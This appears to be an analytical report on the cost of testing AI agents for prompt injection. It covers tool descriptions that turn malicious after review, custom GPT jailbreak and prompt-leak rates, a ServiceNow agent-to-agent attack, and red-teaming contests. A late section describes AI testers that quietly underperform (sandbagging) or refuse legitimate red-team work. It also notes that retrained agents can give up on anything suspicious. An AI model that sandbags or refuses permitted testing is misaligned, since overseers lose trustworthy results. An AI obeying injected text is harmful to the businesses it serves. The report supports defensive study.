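One cheap precaution is to end the test when the agent requests the harmful tool call, before the tool runs. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counts most attacks as successful once the agent makes that request with the right details, whether or not the call goes through. Longer attacks need a realistic response from the tool before they can continue. A language model can simulate the response, as GPT-4 did for InjecAgent, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that the hostile text may fool the simulator too. Some tests need the real service, and the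 shop then pays its fees, such as the $1.29 charged for each ownership record in Kassianik's experiment.

MetaPI also saves money by reusing environments that others built to test whether agents do useful work. It records a normal run, looks for text that an outsider could change, proposes harmful goals and tries up to 12 versions of each attack. It excludes goals that the supposed attacker has a right to pursue. For example, a supplier can raise the amount on its own invoice, but an unrelated email shouldn't be able to change that amount. Starting from 150 tasks in three benchmarks, MetaPI produced 183 attacks on 107 of them. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash without extra defences, the attacks succeeded 44% to 50% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers still screened the tasks from one benchmark by hand, keeping 30 of 50.

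### When a supplier changes a tool

A team that changes nothing may still have to retest, because suppliers can change their tools at any time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes servers that pass a security review and later replace their tool descriptions with malicious ones, and says that the programs connecting agents to these servers do not alert users to the change. In COPEX, attacks succeeded 56% of the time when a tool's behaviour changed after the tool had gained the agent's trust.

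Most changes to connected tools are presumably innocent, but there are many of them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the latest versions of MCP servers had modified 32.5% of their original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that worked at all fell from 73% to 52% in twelve weeks, and any test that relied on a failed server would also break.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the official public list of MCP servers for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, though only 3.3% had a new description. If the shop uses ten servers and each entry has an independent 11.9% chance of changing in a month, the chance of at least one change is 72%. In practice, the risk depends on which servers the shop uses, because three quarters of the entries never changed and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

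The public list is a poor way to find out that a tool has changed. Its descriptions briefly summarize whole servers, and *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records, so the shop has to get the definitions from each server. It could store a fingerprint of every definition it has tested, check the fingerprints each time the agent connects, and suspend any tool whose fingerprint has changed. In a ten-tool agent, one changed tool affects 18 ordered pairs, which cost $270 to retest.

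Bharti recommends a similar check for the public descriptions, along with a periodic review of the whole list. Rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch about a fifth of the new descriptions among servers already on the list.

A fingerprint can't detect when a tool's behavior changes but its description doesn't. *ProbeID* (2026) tries to by resending the same requests and comparing the answers. After 24 hours, the answers from 4 of 59 tools had changed, but 3 of those tools belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change. Someone would have to review alarms like these before paying for a retest.

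### Removing cases instead of testing them

Removing a case often costs the shop less than testing it. Removing one tool from a ten-tool agent eliminates 18 ordered pairs, which saves $270 per run, or about $14,000 a year with weekly tests. Splitting the agent into two agents with five tools each leaves 40 pairs instead of 90, as long as hostile text can't pass between them. The shop can also restrict what a tool does. If the refund program pays only to the original card, ordinary software tests can check that rule and no email can redirect the money, but an email could still trigger a refund that the customer doesn't deserve.

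Debenedetti and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which the agent chose its tools before reading any outside text. This cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5%, because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks needed to send or change something. In 17% of the cases, the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. If the agent always chose exactly the right tools, only those cases, about 107 of the 629, would still need testing. At 100 attempts each, they would cost $535 instead of $3,145. The method fails when the necessary tools can't be determined in advance, and the shop also has to test the choice of tools, since a model makes it.

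Stricter limits can make an agent much less useful. In the MetaPI tests, Wang and colleagues tried CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's tool calls from the user's request and prevents outside text from changing that plan. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday tasks in apps, CaMeL reduced attack success from 50% to zero, though part of that drop may be due to problems delivering the attacks. The agent's score on normal tasks also fell from 82.5% to 33.7%, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens. On a set of command-line tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent also failed to complete any normal tasks.

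## How costs grow with customer-specific configurations

Many companies buy an agent and adapt it instead of building their own. Suppose a software company sells the refund agent to 500 shops. Each shop writes its own refund rules, sets its own refund limit, uploads its own help pages and connects its own tools. One shop's combination of these choices is a configuration, and the software company now has 500 of them running on the same model. Its yearly bill for testing them all is:

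**yearly cost = configurations × releases per year × cost per run**

Netguru's reduced suite costs about $127. Running it on all 500 configurations costs $63,500 per release, or $3.3 million a year if releases are weekly. At 33 minutes per run, testing each release also takes 275 hours. That is more than the 168 hours in a week, so the company would have to test at least two configurations at a time. If it could sort the 500 into 20 types and test one of each, testing would cost $2,540 per release, or about $132,000 a year.

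Testing only the default version costs $127 per release, but the results apply to a configuration that perhaps no shop uses. An edited prompt or wider permissions can make one shop's agent less safe than another's, even when both run on the same model.

### How much configurations differ

The most direct evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025). Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT to which users have added their own instructions, files and tools. The researchers drew a random 5% sample from a list of 349,000 and found 14,904 that still worked. They then used software to send seven kinds of attack to about 4,650 custom GPTs, a number inferred from the published counts. They also tried the same prompts on eight of OpenAI's models without customisation.

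| Attack | Custom GPTs that failed | Uncustomised models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 97% | 4 of 8 |
| Revealing the system prompt | 93% | 0 of 8 |
| Writing a phishing email | 91% | 0 of 8 |
| Writing a social engineering message | 80% | 0 of 8 |
| Writing malicious code | 69% | 2 of 8 |
| Reverse psychology | 51% | 4 of 8 |
| "Do everything now" instructions | 6% | 1 of 8 |

A supplier that had tested only the eight uncustomised models would have recorded passes on three attacks that most custom GPTs failed. The comparison is imperfect because several of those eight models are newer than the ones the custom GPTs probably used. Customisation also didn't always make models more vulnerable, as plain ChatGPT-4 followed the "do everything now" instructions, while 94% of the custom GPTs resisted them.

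The team also asked the strongest and weakest custom GPTs which model they ran on. Ten of the 21 that resisted every attack answered, and all ten named ChatGPT-4 or its Turbo version, as did all 114 that failed every attack. Models don't reliably identify themselves, but the answers suggest that custom GPTs running on the same model can have either the best or the worst results.

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites two more large tests. One covered the 10,000 most popular custom GPTs and found that nearly 90% of system prompts were exposed. The other found high success rates for prompt injection across more than 200 custom GPTs, and outside tools made the problem worse. All of this work tested public assistants, many built on models that are now old, so the failure rates are a poor guide to those of a current business agent. The differences between configurations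 are more likely to carry over to such an agent.

### Settings at fault in a business product

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist product includes AI agents. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security firm AppOmni had found a way to turn these agents against their owners through ordinary settings. Three of them mattered most:

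- Agents that a customer published to the same channel joined one team by default.
- Each published agent was "discoverable" by default, so other agents on its team could hand it tasks.
- Customers could let an agent's tools run without a person's approval.

With these settings, an agent with a harmless job could pass a malicious request to a more powerful one, which could then copy or change confidential records. Agents also normally worked with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout AppOmni's tests and didn't prevent such attacks.

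ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting these risks, but any customer can check these settings. AppOmni recommends human approval for powerful tools and a separate team of agents for each task.

An insecure default is cheap to find because one test covers every customer who has kept it. In this case, though, a supplier that tested each agent alone would have missed the problem, because the danger depended on which agents were on the same team, and that varies by customer.

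### When one configuration can stand in for others

Sorting 500 shops into 20 types saves 96% of the cost, but only if a test of one shop helps predict the results for the other 24 of its type. Obvious ways of sorting may not meet this condition. In the custom GPT study, 55% of the programming assistants wrote the social engineering message, so two picked at random would give the same result only about 51% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Two writing assistants would give the same result on phishing emails about 93% of the time, because nearly all of them failed. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

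For the refund agent, a safe type would have to meet three conditions:

- **Its members share whatever affects security.** That includes the model, filters, sources of outside text, tools, permissions and rules on human approval. They can differ in details such as the shop's name and opening hours.
- **The company tests the most exposed member.** This is the one with the highest refund limit, the most dangerous tools and the fewest safeguards. If no single shop has all of these, the company can build an artificial configuration that does. A failure there is a reason to look at the real shops more closely.
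- **The company notices when a shop changes type.** A program can compare each shop's settings with the tested ones every day, at almost no cost.

Prompts are the hardest part to sort, because shops write them in free text and one sentence can undo a rule. The company could offer a standard prompt with blanks for details such as the return period, and treat any shop that writes its own as an outlier.

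Platforms can also limit how much configurations differ. UiPath's *September 2026* (2026) release notes describe policies that an agent must satisfy before a customer can publish it, including a minimum score, a rule on when to involve a person, and limits on response length and the number of steps. Fewer permitted settings should mean fewer types of configuration to test. The limits on length and steps also cap the cost of each probe.

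### A cheaper plan for 500 shops

Even careful sorting will put some shops in the wrong type, so the company needs a way to find its mistakes. It could combine four kinds of test on each weekly release:

| Test | What the company runs | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline | Full suite on the default configuration | $630 |
| Differences | Five affected categories on each of 20 types | $425 |
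| Known outliers | Reduced suite on ten shops that fit no type | $1,270 |
| Random sample | Reduced suite on 25 of the other 490 shops | $3,175 |
| Total | | $5,500 |

This costs $286,000 a year, 91% less than testing every shop on every release. The numbers of outliers, affected categories and sampled shops are invented, and the prices are Netguru's estimates.

The baseline tests check for failures that all shops share, such as a new model obeying hidden instructions more readily. The difference tests cover only what sets a type of shop apart. For shops that let the agent read attachments, for example, the company would test attacks hidden in attachments and skip categories it judges attachments unlikely to affect, though that judgement can be wrong.

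The random sample checks those judgements. If a sampled shop fails an attack that its type passed, and repeat trials confirm the difference, the company should split the type or treat that shop as an outlier. It should then look for other shops with the same setting.

The company can test more shops for the same money if it shuffles the list once and works through it, rather than drawing a completely new sample each week. Working through the list reaches all 490 shops within 20 weeks, while new weekly samples would leave about a third of them untested. Suppose five of the shops have a dangerous configuration that nobody has noticed. One week's sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and after 12 weeks of working through the list, the chance of having reached at least one is 99%.

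Testing a shop doesn't guarantee finding its weakness, because the reduced suite can easily miss a rare failure. Twenty weeks is also a long time to leave a serious mistake in place. For settings that are dangerous in themselves, such as a $5,000 refund limit with no human approval, the company can search all 500 configurations instead of waiting for an attack to succeed. This kind of check suits the problems AppOmni found, since a program can list every agent that is discoverable and can act without approval.

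### Who tests what

Labs test their models and their own products, and some now sell or supply tools for testing customers' agents. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, the company behind the testing tool that Netguru used. OpenAI plans to build automated red-teaming into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents, to help those companies find weaknesses such as data leaks and tool misuse. TechInformed noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how it would package these features commercially. It also listed tools or guidance from Google, Amazon and Microsoft that help customers check or protect their agents.

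Platforms test the product their customers share. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn AIUC-1, a security and safety certificate for AI agents. Its platform runs more than three million agents. Testing each one with Netguru's reduced suite would cost about $381 million, so platforms are unlikely to do it.

ElevenLabs customers don't inherit its AIUC-1 certificate. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article on the company's site, reports that customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met and then seek certification for their own agents. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it took four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. This is encouraging, but it is one example that ElevenLabs chose.

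In an article on ServiceNow's community site, Gouy gives customers a similar responsibility. He tells them to test after a platform upgrade, a model change, or an edit to an agent's instructions or tools, and warns that even minor edits can have dramatic effects.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has separate audit guidelines for each party:

- Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* include automated model updates and retraining in what a provider should audit.
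- Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* include an application's AI features and the outside services it depends on.
- Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* call for an independent assessment at least once a year, covering outside services as well as the customer's own practices.

Although someone is formally responsible for every layer, each party has a reason to leave testing the configured agent to another. If a shop's agent pays out wrong refunds, the shop loses the money, so the lab has little reason to test that shop's settings. Testing every shop's settings would cost the software company $3.3 million a year, much more than documenting a warning about a risky setting. The shop may assume that the software company's certificate covers its settings. If the shop does pay for tests and finds a flaw in the shared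 product, the other 499 shops get the fix for free.

The software company can run the tests most cheaply, because it can see all 500 configurations and group them. A shop that ran the reduced suite on its own every week would pay $6,604 a year, while the combined plan costs $572 per shop. The company could add the $572 to its price. Some shops may refuse to let it run attacks against their private prompts and data, and those shops would have to pay for their own tests.

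### What certification requires after a change

AIUC-1 sets a fixed interval for retests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote the standard, included the text of its 15 July 2026 release with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. With the annual audit that Limebear describes, the schedule is:

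| When | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| At least every three months | Adversarial tests, and outside tests for harmful or off-topic answers, invented facts, unsafe tool calls and risks specific to the agent |
| Before a change that the company has listed as needing approval | Internal tests, a risk assessment and sign-off by a named person |
| Every year | A new audit of all the controls |

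The standard does not require an outside retest when a configuration changes, though AIUC's separate recertification rules may add conditions. Under the three-month rule alone, a company that releases weekly makes 13 releases between outside tests, and a change waits more than six weeks on average for an outside test.

The internal tests depend on a list of changes that the company writes itself. AIUC-1 says the list should include the choice of model, material edits to the main prompt, added or removed safeguards, changes to the user's workflow, and anything else with a material effect. Its example of a material effect is a 10% change in evaluation results. A company can't know whether a change has had that effect until it runs the evaluation, and the threshold is far too loose for rare failures. If the refund agent's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, its pass rate falls only from 99%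 to 98%.

The standard's list doesn't mention new tools or wider permissions by name. But in a submission to the Financial Stability Board dated a week later, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after material changes to its tools, permissions, transaction limits, memory or data sources, among other things. AIUC prefers a targeted retest to a full one "where the unaffected boundary can be demonstrated". Difference tests are safe under the same condition, which is hard to meet when one model handles all of the agent's work.

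AIUC also says that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use of the product is properly configured. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the standard assesses specific deployments and that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest. The software company could therefore certify one of its 500 configurations and display the badge.

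In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that the seller decides what counts as an agent and which tools and data the certificate covers. He tells buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditors examined, and to request the latest quarterly results. He also sees a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That gives AIUC a reason to test insured agents carefully, but it gives little protection to a shop whose configuration is outside both the certificate and the policy.

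Other schemes rely less on a fixed three-month interval. Draft wording from HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, has assessors check records of how often a company tests its AI system. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for customers call for at least one independent assessment a year, plus audits in response to significant changes. AIUC-1 leaves such changes to internal testing.

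The software company could keep the quarterly outside tests and also run a difference test whenever a shop makes a significant change. Each difference test would cover five categories and cost about $21. If all 500 shops made one such change a month, these tests would cost $127,500 a year, less than the $165,100 that the company already spends on its random sample.

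## Whether cheap automated testing replaces human experts

If a person needed five minutes to write, send and check each probe, Netguru's full suite of 12,600 probes would take 1,050 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $105,000, compared with about $630 for the automated run. Both the time and the hourly rate are assumptions, but manual testing would cost more under any realistic figures. A red team also has to find new attacks, decide which reported failures matter and get the agent repaired, and cheap probes can add to that work.

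### Repeating known attacks

Software should do nearly all regression testing. Each test has to follow the same steps every time, and a person would lose concentration long before the last probe. The stored attacks still need regular replacement because they go out of date quickly.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce several well-known attacks on agents that operate a computer. One of them had succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o. Hand-written versions failed in all 40 trials against newer models. By the rule of three, 40 failures only put the success rate below about 7.5%, and the copies may have been weaker. Even so, a company that bought this set of attacks in 2026 would have learned little from running it.

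Attacks written by skilled people also go out of date. OpenAI took prompt injections that contestants had written for a public contest in late 2025 and ran them against GPT-5.6, which came out the following summer. None of them worked. The judge marked one as a success, but a person checked it and found that the judge was wrong.

### Finding new attacks: the evidence from 2025

Dreadnode, a security company that sells automated red-teaming, runs a website where people try to trick protected AI systems into giving up secrets. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

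Persistence probably explains some of that gap. The researchers had to guess which sessions were automated, and they initially labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual. A visitor who tried three prompts and left therefore counted as a failed manual attack, while someone who wrote a script had already shown some skill and commitment. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, which would cost about $24 at five cents per attempt, while manual sessions averaged 8, which would cost 40 cents.

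Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and software explore variations on them. Their figures support this only weakly, because purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed efforts 63.1%. People may have turned to software after failing by hand, which would leave more of the hard cases in the mixed group.

In a second Dreadnode study, AI agents attacked the challenges themselves. Dawson (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Have AI Red Team Capabilities?*, reports that the best of them, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of 70. A successful run cost $0.89 on average and a failed one $8.91, because agents kept spending on challenges they couldn't solve. If a fraction p of runs succeed, each success costs about:

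**cost per success = $0.89 + $8.91 × (1 − p) / p**

The cost per success is $9.80 when half the agent's runs succeed and about $81 when one in ten does. At $100 an hour, $81 would pay for 49 minutes of an expert's time. An agent that usually fails can therefore still be worth running if an expert would need more than 49 minutes to do the same work.

Dawson also reports that agents were more than 5,000 times faster than people on the hardest challenges. This probably overstates the labour saved. The earlier study measured the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including any nights and weekends in between. If the later study timed people the same way, much of the difference is time when the user wasn't working.

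People outperformed an automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The study compared the search with a contest of more than 500 participants on 29 shared scenarios from AgentDojo. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, making up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario.

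That comparison sets hundreds of people against a single run of the automated search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would have done considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied from run to run. But they noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks.

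At five cents per query, the search would have cost at most $1,160, not counting the attacking model. The contest's seven ranked prizes totaled $14,600, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The contest covered more than these 29 scenarios, so the real difference in cost was smaller than the difference between these totals. A company might reasonably run the search first and pay people to attack only the scenarios where it finds no successful attack.

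Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for labs, ran a much larger contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several labs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The prizes totalled $171,800, or about $2.77 per successful attack.

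AutoRISE's searches found successful attacks for 7 to 29 cents each, though these were against chat models without tools. The contest's attacks were also useful after it ended. The organisers selected 4,700 of them as a benchmark, at about $37 each in prize money, and some worked on models that had not been in the contest. Neither cost includes the organisers' or researchers' time.

### Whether the gap closed in 2026

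OpenAI published the most important recent comparison in July 2026. It had GPT-Red write new attacks against GPT-5.1 for scenarios from the late-2025 contest, apparently the one CAISI reported on. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

The 13% human success rate in OpenAI's paper is a low benchmark. The paper describes it as an average, and an ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched it by writing a single attack per scenario without first trying it on the target. Most submissions also failed in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, yet the contestants together broke every scenario. The 13% average therefore does not rule out a few excellent attackers who would have done much better.

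For a company like the shop, GPT-5.5's result may matter more than GPT-Red's, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. GPT-5.5 became much more effective when it could test its draft attacks on the target. By mid-2026, a general-purpose model with suitable software and no special training in attacks could therefore outperform the average contestant on these scenarios.

OpenAI also compared the two models on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Expensive training seems to help mainly on difficult targets.

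Hacking contests offer a comparison from ordinary security. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a November 2025 contest in which human teams and AI-assisted teams attempted the same 36 challenges. AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster, but the only team to finish all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI-assisted team finished 32.

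The organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training and so benefits if companies keep hiring people. Its results still fit the pattern in the other studies, where the answer depends on which people the software has to beat:

| Study | Software | People | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 69.5% | 47.6% | Everyone who tried a challenge by hand |
| Nasr and colleagues | 69% | 75% | The best of three individuals |
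| Nasr and colleagues | 69% | 100% | All contestants as a group |
| Pogorelec | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 | The best human team; the "software" team also had human members |
| OpenAI | 84% | 13% | Contestants on average |

Software has overtaken the average contestant at breaking a scenario that someone else has defined. OpenAI did not report how its strongest contestants did, so it is unclear whether software has also overtaken the best people. Having a fresh group of experts attack GPT-5.6 would be a good way to find out. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and the experts might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never explored.

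These comparisons also leave out the choice of what to attack. OpenAI acknowledges that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. It also says that GPT-Red has had less training in attacks that use images or take several turns of conversation.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether an automated system's attacks are original. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed a very similar approach among the common strategies people used in the spring 2025 contest. GPT-Red may well have found it independently, which would still be impressive.

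Ordinary use can reveal problems that neither kind of attacker was looking for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of staff used a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Software can now repeat those tests cheaply, but staff had to use the model before OpenAI knew the tests were needed.

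### Judging which failures matter

Suppose a judge flags 2% of the probes in Netguru's full run and a person spends ten minutes on each report. The cost of triage is:

**triage cost = probes × share flagged × hours per report × hourly pay**

With 12,600 probes, this gives 252 reports and 42 hours of work. At $100 an hour, triage costs $4,200, nearly seven times the $630 for computing. Except for the number of probes, these inputs are assumptions, and the total is very sensitive to them:

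| Share flagged | Reports | 2 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | $42 | $210 | $630 |
| 0.3% | 38 | $126 | $630 | $1,890 |
| 2% | 252 | $840 | $4,200 | $12,600 |
| 10% | 1,260 | $4,200 | $21,000 | $63,000 |

If triage takes ten minutes per report, it costs more than computing once the judge flags more than 0.3% of probes. A judge that often raises false alarms can exceed that rate even when the agent is very safe.

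Automation can increase the demand for people. Suppose the shop used to pay for one manual test a year, with 500 probes at five minutes each, or about 42 hours of work. An automated run sends 25 times as many probes and needs the same 42 hours for triage. If the shop runs it every week, triage takes 2,184 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job, and costs $218,400. Total human work grows 52-fold, even though human work per probe falls by 96%.

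Cheaper tokens won't help the shop much, because triage makes up 87% of the $4,830 combined cost of triage and computing. If computing costs fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, triage would make up 99% of the total. Cutting triage time from ten minutes per report to eight would save more than getting all the computing for free.

Dreadnode's *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026) proposes that an AI agent run the attack campaign while a person sets the direction. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator used the system to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The article warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security. Reviewing those findings at ten minutes each would take about 39 hours, 13 times as long as the attacks. Delegating the review to AI can also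 waste analysts' time, which *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) lists among the risks of handing it too much security work.

The shop can reduce the work without handing it all to a model. Automated attackers often send many versions of one attack, so software can group the reports. If the 252 reports fall into 25 groups and a person reads two from each, triage takes a little over eight hours and costs about $830. But one group may contain both a harmless success and a serious one. The same trick might get a $5 refund in one probe and a $500 refund in another, so the software should group reports by the agent's action as well as the attack's wording.

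A program can check the fake ledger to determine whether a refund happened, and a model can draft the severity rating. People are still useful for disputed cases. In the spring 2025 contest, automated judges gave the first verdict, and contestants could appeal to experts from government institutes. Nasr and colleagues also needed human judges for appeals because automatic scoring sometimes failed.

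Severity depends on facts about the business that a general AI judge doesn't have. An agent that reveals which warehouse holds a parcel does no harm at most shops, but at a jeweller's it might help thieves. CART's developers found that AI judges agree less about severity than about whether an attack worked. A company can write its priorities into the judge's instructions, so people do some of the work earlier and don't have to repeat it at every release.

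### Repairing the agent

Finding more failures also means more to fix. Suppose triage reduces the 252 reports to five separate weaknesses, and each takes two working days to fix and retest. The repairs take 80 hours and cost $8,000, almost twice as much as the triage. These numbers are invented, but security teams seem to have trouble keeping up. *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) describes data from the security company Cobalt, in which companies had fixed only 38% of the vulnerabilities that testers found in language-model applications. The average time to fix one rose from 19 days to 36 in a year.

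If those fixes take 36 days and the shop tests every week, about five more runs will report the same weakness before anyone removes it. The triage software has to recognise these repeats, or people will review the same problem six times.

Labs can automate part of the repair by training a model on the attacks that succeeded against it, but the quality of those attacks matters more than their number. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which researchers attacked one small model with two automated tools, then retrained a separate copy on each tool's successful attacks. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks did worse against new attacks than the copy trained on 4,282, failing in up to 19 of 40 tasks compared with 11.

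The same thing happened in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They attributed this at least partly to repetition, since both tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. The test is small and uses only tasks that simple attacks had already broken. Still, it suggests that a red team should not measure its work by the number of successful attacks, and that a person who contributes a few new techniques could be worth more than thousands of further probes.

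The researchers then automated some of that variety by rewarding the attacking tool for techniques it hadn't used before. They also trained the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on the retrained agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that revised their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. One retrained model completed 65% of its normal work, up from 62% before retraining.

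It is important to measure whether a repaired agent still does its job, because a repair can make it useless. Zorz notes that standard training can teach agents to give up whenever they see suspicious data. A refund agent that rejects every unusual email would pass many security tests but deny refunds to customers with unusual problems. Software can measure how much fraud the agent stops and how many good customers it turns away, but the shop's managers have to decide how many good customers they are willing to turn away to stop one fraud.

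Most deployers can't retrain their supplier's model, but they can edit a prompt, restrict a tool or require human approval for large payments. An AI coding agent may be able to make these changes, but a person should approve any that alter what customers can do. Requiring approval for large payments also creates permanent work. If a customer service agent handles 100 refunds a day above the limit and a person spends two minutes on each, the approvals cost more than $120,000 a year.

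### AI testers that do less than they could

Replacing people with AI testers assumes the testers will try hard to find flaws. A model might have ethical doubts about red-teaming, because the work involves writing fraudulent emails and trying to steal data. If those doubts led it to quietly make less effort, that would be particularly dangerous, because a clean report could mean either that the target is very secure or that the tester barely tried.

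Open refusals take up time, but they are easier to deal with because the operator knows that the test did not happen. Dreadnode's agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the goal as harmful, according to Help Net Security. For the Llama Scout study, the developers therefore used a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot as both attacker and judge.

A company can check for hidden underperformance by planting weaknesses in a copy of its agent and counting how many the tester finds. Suppose a tester finds 80% of them at full capability and 50% when it underperforms. If the company plants 20 weaknesses and sets the passing score at 14, the tester passes about 91% of the time at full capability and about 6% of the time when it underperforms. These pass rates assume that the weaknesses are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't change the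 chance of finding another.

Someone has to design the planted weaknesses and replace them regularly. A model might also recognise them and try harder on the copy than on the real agent. Using testers from two labs gives some extra protection, and so does having an expert attack a small sample of the scenarios that the AI tester reported as secure. One day a month of the expert's time costs $9,600 a year at the assumed rate, less than a third of what the shop pays for its weekly computing.

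### What security teams say, and what vendors sell

Cobalt's survey of 455 security professionals, published in June 2026, is the main evidence that buyers have become more sceptical of automation. Salivio reports that support for fully automated testing fell from 29% to 9% in a year, while 47% now prefer a mix of automated and human testing. 78% said automated scanners had missed a critical vulnerability at their organisation.

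A fall of 20 percentage points is too large to be sampling error with about 450 people in each survey. However, the two surveys questioned different people, so some of the change could come from who took part. News reports also differ on what the figure means. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as the share of organisations that rely solely on AI automation for testing, which is a measure of practice rather than opinion.

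Cobalt sells tests led by people, and a small number of the respondents were its customers. The survey has no figure for human testers comparable to the 78%, though they also miss things. The share of respondents who favour automated testing for low-risk systems rose by 22 percentage points to 47%, which does not help Cobalt's case for human-led tests. Security teams seem to be dividing the work by risk, which is sensible if a missed failure in a low-risk system costs less than a day of an expert's time.

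The companies that promote automation have interests too. OpenAI owns Promptfoo and sells the models that many automated tests use. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a large security company, has announced a deal for Dreadnode, which produced two of the 2025 comparisons and the Llama Scout study.

The last study's 85% success rate came from a medium-sized open model released in April 2025, and the three hours covered only a few of the system's attack types. A comprehensive assessment takes days. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of system with little history of attacks. Nobody has formally compared his agent with experts, but his view deserves some weight because he would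 profit from the opposite claim.

However, automated testing can be worthwhile without outperforming experts. OpenAI argues that human exercises take a long time to design and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model. The shop has a simpler version of this problem. An expert who charges $100 an hour and needs a week for each test would cost $208,000 a year to test every weekly release. Few shops would pay that, so without automated tests, most releases would realistically go untested.

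### Demand, pay and prizes

Rising prizes in a red-teaming contest sponsored by AI labs suggest that automation is not replacing expert attackers. If it were, labs might spend less on finding them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000, 75% more than the one in spring 2025. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the October contest.

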